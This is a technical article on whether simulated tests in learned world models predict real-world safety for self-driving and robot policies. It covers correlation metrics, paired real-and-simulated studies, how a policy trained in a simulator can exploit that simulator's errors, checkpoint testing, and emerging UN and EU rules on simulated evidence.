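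That conclusion goes too far. NuRec is itself a simulator, and the two set-ups shared the same traffic and physics, so any error in how other vehicles moved would have affected both. The comparison also counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of the path in the original recording, where NuRec's images are good enough to serve as a reference. The test therefore provides no evidence that the two set-ups agree farther from that path, where generated video is most useful.

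The ranking was fairly easy to reproduce. Three of the four policies were the same planner, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two or one of its cameras. A random order in OmniDreams would match the NuRec order one time in 24, so the match is probably not luck. But developers often have to choose between versions that differ much less than the four-camera and one-camera planners do.

The fourth policy came first in both simulators. It is the most relevant to exploitation because NVIDIA started with the weights of the OmniDreams video model and trained the network further to plan a path. The policy might do unusually well on OmniDreams images because they resemble what it learned to generate. Any such advantage can't fully explain its lead, because it also came first in NuRec.

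In another closed-loop test, on 574 scenes, this policy had collisions in 4.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. Most of the difference came from rear collisions, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%. If the vehicles behind were following recorded paths, they could not brake for a car that drove more slowly than the human had. In that case, part of the improvement may come from matching the human driver's speed more closely, which would matter less in real traffic, where drivers behind can brake.

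The images also get worse during a run. In a test of 20-second videos from a model trained with NVIDIA's improved method, the FVD score (lower is better) rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. With the earlier method, it reached 409.2. The policy comparison also used 20-second runs, so the policies probably saw their least realistic images near the end.

NVIDIA needs a faster decoder to run OmniDreams in real time. A standard vehicle-detection network scored 0.376 on images generated with that decoder and 0.400 on images generated without it, where higher is better. The comparison also made every policy wait 533 milliseconds between plans, because OmniDreams generates video in chunks. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 8 metres in that time. A policy that could have reacted sooner on the road may therefore look worse than it is, but no policy can exploit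 this error.

NVIDIA recommends OmniDreams for training as well as testing, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports no experiment in which a policy improved by driving in the simulator. Starting a policy from the video model's weights doesn't count, because the policy's actions earn no reward in the generated world. NVIDIA sees promise in training one network both to generate the scene and to drive in it. Wu and colleagues avoided updating the scene generator and the policy together in CoPhy because they expected training to collapse.

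### What the companies leave out

An outsider would need simulated and real scores for the same policies, before and after the company trained or selected them in the simulator, to detect exploitation. The accounts of GAIA-3, the Waymo World Model and OmniDreams don't include such a set. They also leave out how many versions of a policy the developers compared before choosing one, which affects how likely it is that the chosen version scored best because of a simulator error.

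This silence isn't evidence that the policies exploit their simulators, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep test results private. Competitors could learn from the results how good each policy is and where it fails. A company whose simulator matched real driving very closely might want to protect that advantage as much as another would want to hide a poor result.

The lack of reported exploitation also isn't evidence that there is none, because a company may not know about a flaw that its policies exploit, as happened with the missing pitch in comma.ai's simulator. Developers would have far fewer chances to notice a flaw that appears only in emergencies.

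Publishing more would help, but companies have no agreed test whose results they could publish. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. Until one is, each company can choose its own measure for a claim such as "closely mirrors".

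## Comparing simulated results with real driving

Wayve says its simulated tests with GAIA-3 agree with real driving. Such a claim could be based on paired runs, in which the same policy drives the same situation on the road and in the simulator. It could also be based on testing several policies in both settings and finding that their scores correlate, or only that the policies rank in the same order.

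Researchers usually measure how well the scores of several policies agree with Pearson's correlation coefficient. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in the simulator and $y_i$ on the road, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, the coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient between simulated and real scores equals 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is close to 0 if they have no linear relationship. A simulator that overrates every policy by 20 points can still have a coefficient of 1. Such a simulator would be useful for choosing between policies, but its scores would not show whether any of them is safe enough.

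### Paired runs on real roads

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives with simulated versions of the same scenes. The team, mostly from NVIDIA, used 138 drives through intersections and 75 along curvy roads, all with the same driving policy, and rebuilt the scenes from the recordings in an internal simulator. For each real drive and its simulated version, they measured the car's smallest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the centre of the lane. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both measures, and it reached 0.995 for the smallest distance at intersections.

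These coefficients compare results across scenes for one policy. At an almost empty intersection, the nearest car is far away in both the real and simulated versions no matter how the policy drives, so differences between scenes could produce much of the correlation. The policy probably also stayed close to the path it had taken on the road, where a reconstruction is most accurate. The result is good evidence that the simulator reproduces this policy's typical driving in these scenes, but much weaker evidence that it would score a different policy correctly.

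Luo and colleagues use the pairs to estimate average real performance from fewer real drives. With $F_i$ for the real result in scene $i$, $G_i$ for the simulated result in the same scene, and $G'_j$ for the results of $k$ extra simulated scenes, their estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j,$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the simulated results count. Suppose the simulator overstates every distance by 2 metres. This lowers the first average by $2\beta$ and raises the second by $2\beta$, so the error cancels. At intersections, 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave an estimate of the smallest distance as precise as 807 real drives would have given alone.

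The same cancellation would remove a false gain that a policy had learned to get by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, if the real drives use that policy and include the situations in which it exploits the flaw. If those situations make up one scene in 1,000, a sample of 138 real drives has only about a 13% chance of including one. Luo and colleagues limit their claims to average performance and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

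They also tested a four-legged robot whose policy had learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. Over 200 pairs, the correlation between its simulated and real errors in following a commanded velocity was only 0.07. Exploitation could cause this, but so could a lack of variation in the real errors. The reported figures imply that these were typically within about 0.06 of their average of 0.48, so the simulator had little variation to predict.

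### Comparing many policies in another simulator

*DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real intersections in CARLA, gives three practical reasons for not having compared many driving policies on real roads. Traffic at a real intersection never repeats exactly, so two policies can't face the same test. Controlling the traffic could endanger other road users. A research model also needs considerable engineering before it can run in a car, whose sensors and controls differ from those in the simulator.

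*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tests the two-stage scoring method behind NAVSIM v2. This method gives the most weight to the follow-up views closest to where a planner's first plan ended, because the car would be most likely to reach them. The study was able to compare 83 planners because it used another simulator, nuPlan, instead of real driving.

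The two-stage scores correlated with nuPlan's closed-loop scores at 0.89, compared with 0.83 for single-stage scores. A planner's average distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with its closed-loop score, which fits comma.ai's experience with trajectory error.

This experiment has two limits as evidence about learned simulators. The planners in nuPlan received the exact positions of the road and other road users, so the comparison didn't test whether generated or reconstructed images lead a policy to drive as it would on a real street. Also, the 46 learned planners were variants of only two designs.

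### Robot policies in a Veo video model

The closest example with a learned video simulator and many real trials comes from robotics. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) report a Google DeepMind test with more than 1,600 real trials. They further trained Google's Veo 2 video model on robot data to predict what four cameras would record as a two-armed robot carries out a series of commanded movements.

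Eight versions of a policy attempted five kinds of task in the video model and on the real robot. The researchers varied the objects, backgrounds and wording of the instructions, which gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second generated video and marked it as a success or a failure. The success rates predicted by the video model ranked the eight versions accurately and had a strong linear correlation with the real rates.

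To measure errors in ranking, the researchers use the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. With $R_i$ for the real success rate of policy $i$ among $n$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}_{ij},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good therefore costs little, and swapping a good one with a bad one costs a lot.

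The researchers also tested the best policy in scenes changed in four ways, by adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They edited the starting image for the video model and recreated the same scene on a real table. The video model correctly predicted that the toys would affect the policy least and the unfamiliar object most. Across the four conditions, the correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. An MMRV of 0.06 could result from ranking two of the conditions in the wrong order when their real success rates differ by 12 percentage points.

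A correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence when it comes from so few conditions. Chance alone would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about 14% of the time with four points and about 6% of the time with five. The comparison of eight policies is stronger evidence.

The video model predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved, the reverse of the optimistic bias that *AD-R1* describes in driving, but this did not spoil the ranking. The model also made errors when the gripper touched things, especially small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Eight-second episodes leave little time for such errors to build up, and Choromanski and colleagues say that generating consistent videos of a minute or more is an unsolved problem.

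The video model also helped find dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This check can confirm failures seen in simulation, but it can't find failures that don't appear there, because nobody would know which scenes to recreate.

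All eight policies had learned from demonstrations on real robots. They had never been rewarded for outcomes in the video model, so they had no opportunity to adapt to its errors.

### How one policy can break a good correlation

Suppose a developer tests a simulator with five driving policies, A to E, that learned only from recorded driving. The developer then trains a sixth policy, F, to maximize reward inside the simulator. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

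| Policy | Trained in the simulator? | Simulator score | Road score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 60 | 58 |
| B | No | 66 | 63 |
| C | No | 71 | 70 |
| D | No | 77 | 74 |
| E | No | 82 | 80 |
| F | Yes | 90 | 50 |

The first five policies rank in the same order in both columns, and the correlation between their scores is above 0.99. From these five, the developer could reasonably conclude that the simulator is accurate, and would then choose F, which is the worst of the six on the road. Including F lowers the correlation to about 0.01.

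The earlier coefficient was correct for policies like A to E, which rarely entered situations where the simulator's errors would have raised their scores. Training steered F towards those situations, and the coefficient gave no information about them. For the same reason, a world model that is accurate on human driving may be inaccurate for a policy that drives differently.

A larger comparison could hide the problem even if it included F. If the developer had tested 82 policies with the same spread of scores as A to E, adding F would lower the correlation only to about 0.86. Most researchers would call that strong, but the policy with the highest simulated score would still be the worst on the road. A developer who plans to use the policy that scores highest in simulation should therefore check its real score, even when the overall correlation is high.

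### Testing saved checkpoints

Developers often report only the score at the end of training. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, for example, reports that a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a world model had a better collision rate than the baseline in 1,000 simulated scenes. Both real improvement and simulator exploitation can produce such a result. To tell them apart, developers have to score the policy throughout training, both in the training simulator and outside it.

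The developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and tests each one in the training simulator, a separately built simulator, and a real car on a closed track or on the road. All three tests should use scenes the policy has not seen, because overfitting to the training scenes could otherwise look like exploitation.

Suppose four successive checkpoints score 70, 78, 84 and 89 in the training simulator and 68, 75, 73 and 66 on the track. Up to the second checkpoint, training improves the policy's real driving. After that, the simulated score keeps rising while the real one falls, which are the first two signs of exploitation. The developer can compare videos of the second and fourth checkpoints in the scenes where the simulated score rose most. If the later policy no longer slows down for pedestrians at the kerb, the next step is to check what happens to those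 pedestrians in the simulator.

The developer then corrects the suspected error and scores the same four checkpoints again. If the fourth no longer beats the second in the repaired simulator, the error caused its gain. If the fourth still wins, the problem may be a reward that overvalues speed, or a real car that responds differently to the policy's commands. The repair should change as little else as possible. Adding new training data, as Yan and colleagues did with their failure clips, can alter many parts of a world model and make the cause harder to identify.

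Scoring old checkpoints again takes little compute because it requires no further training. Training a new policy in the repaired simulator takes longer, but it tests whether the policy will find another error to exploit, which rescoring does not.

Track testing is the most expensive part. A developer needs about 140 runs per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 85%, and about 2,300 per checkpoint for a drop from 99% to 98%. Using difficult scenes with dummies makes the test more practical because failures are more common in them. The developer can also choose the scenes where the two simulators disagree most, but a policy's average score in those scenes will not represent its everyday driving.

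Under *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a manufacturer submits simulated results for a grid of test conditions to Euro NCAP, a crash-test programme. Euro NCAP then picks some of the conditions at random and tests the real car in them on a track. This is a useful safeguard because a manufacturer that doesn't know which conditions will be picked can't tune its simulation to those alone.

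Developers have used parts of the checkpoint test. Goff and colleagues scored comma.ai's policies in MetaDrive and in customers' cars, but they compared finished policies instead of checkpoints from one training run. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a version of openpilot that was adapted with rollouts from AlpaSim alone, then scored in AlpaSim, in two other simulators, HUGSIM and Odyssey, and on NAVSIM. The developers acknowledge using one set of test scenes to choose both the training recipe and the final version. Scores on those scenes could therefore be too high because of selection as well as training, and the other simulators provide a useful check.

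### Mistakes that two simulators share

A separately built simulator can still make the same mistakes as the training simulator. If both are world models trained on recordings from the same fleet, pedestrians may vanish in both, just as the members of an ensemble can share an error. A policy that learned to exploit this flaw would then score higher in both simulators, and only the track tests could reveal the problem.

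Driving recordings from a different company may not help much, since its drivers also avoid collisions. A hand-built simulator is a better check for disappearing pedestrians, because a pedestrian there stays in the scene until a programmed rule removes her. The hand-built simulator has its own faults, but they are unlikely to favour the same driving behaviour.

Simulators can share sources of error other than training data. AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey all render reconstructions of real scenes, so all may become less accurate when a policy drives far from the recorded path. In the tests of *Lao Siji* in AlpaSim, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A second simulator with the same replayed traffic would also fail to show how other drivers respond when the policy's car cuts in. If two simulators use the same scoring program or vehicle model, a mistake in it will affect both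 scores.

A developer can test how well a second simulator reveals exploited errors by planting one in a copy of the training simulator. For example, the developer could make pedestrians disappear from some scenes in the copy, train a policy there until it exploits the error, and then score that policy in the second simulator. If the score doesn't fall, the second simulator probably wouldn't reveal a similar error that nobody had planted.

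A difference between a policy's scores in two simulators doesn't show which simulator is wrong. The policy may score lower in the second because that simulator's images look unfamiliar, even though it would drive well on a real street. The developer still needs real-world tests to find out, but can concentrate them on the scenes where the scores differ.

### How many miles would be enough?

Crashes are too rare for ordinary driving on public roads to give quick answers. If crashes happen independently at an average of one per $M$ miles, the probability of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-m/M}$. A policy that crashes at the US rate Wayve cites, once per 535,000 miles, would have a 5% chance of driving this far without a crash:

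$$m = M \ln 20 \approx 535{,}000 \times 3.0 \approx 1.6 \text{ million miles}.$$

A policy would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to give 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher than the US rate. A hundred cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need 80 days to cover that distance. If one crash occurs, the required distance rises to about 2.5 million miles.

Detecting that training made a policy worse takes much longer. Suppose the old version crashes at the US rate and the new one crashes 20% more often. The developer would have to drive about 180 million miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's cars had driven close to that many miles autonomously in total by February 2026.

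A simulator error that a policy exploits might affect only one kind of situation. If it doubles the crash risk in a situation that accounts for 1% of crashes, the overall crash rate rises by 1%. Detecting that increase from total crashes would take more than 60 billion miles of driving with each version. Even if a large fleet did record an increase, nobody could tell from the crash count alone whether a simulator error, the weather or a change of routes caused it.

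Near misses, hard braking and driver interventions happen more often than crashes, so developers can get results from them sooner. But they measure safety less directly, and drivers differ in when they intervene. Road data are most useful when developers look for a specific behaviour. If the checkpoint test suggests that a policy has stopped slowing down for pedestrians, the developer can check its speed near pedestrians in thousands of ordinary drives without waiting for a crash.

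### Rules for simulated evidence

Regulators now accept simulated results as part of the evidence for a driverless car if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, use validated virtual test environments, and keep monitoring the cars in service. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

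The forum adopted the rules under two international agreements because some countries, including the United States and China, belong to only one of them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal to amend the version that covers those two countries. The proposal would require manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's purpose and identify its limitations.

The European Union has had its own rules since 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. Part of one annex covers how to assess the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", including the documents that manufacturers must supply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking and left that part unchanged. The new UN rules don't cover driver assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible. A separate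 UN regulation, published on EUR-Lex, covers those systems and has its own annex on virtual toolchains.

The UN amendment summary and the section headings in the EU rules concern the simulation toolchain, but neither mentions policies tested in the same simulator they trained in. The proposed duty to identify a toolchain's limitations comes closest to covering this case, because a simulator can be accurate enough to test policy E in the hypothetical table and still be misleading about policy F. A manufacturer that took this duty seriously would record where each policy had trained as well as how accurate the simulator is. An authority that asked only for a general correlation could approve the simulator based on policies A to E and then accept its score for F.

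UN experts are still working on related questions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on replacing some physical vehicle tests with virtual ones did not settle how to define levels of credibility or how to use safety margins to account for uncertainty. A UN reference document on AI is due in June 2027.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a safety claim needs more than accurate prediction, including explicit assumptions, limits on where the system may operate, and an account of what would change if conditions changed. For example, a world model may learn that crashes are more common in fog, but a safety engineer has to know how much worse a particular car drives as visibility falls.

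Zou doesn't discuss policies tested in the simulator they trained in. Wang and colleagues do, and their rule that results from that simulator alone can't certify the policy is stricter than a general requirement that simulators be credible. The training simulator can still help find faults. If the policy crashes there and engineers reproduce the crash on a track, the fault is real, whatever other errors the simulator makes. If the policy passes a test there, the manufacturer needs evidence from outside the simulator before it can count the pass towards safety.
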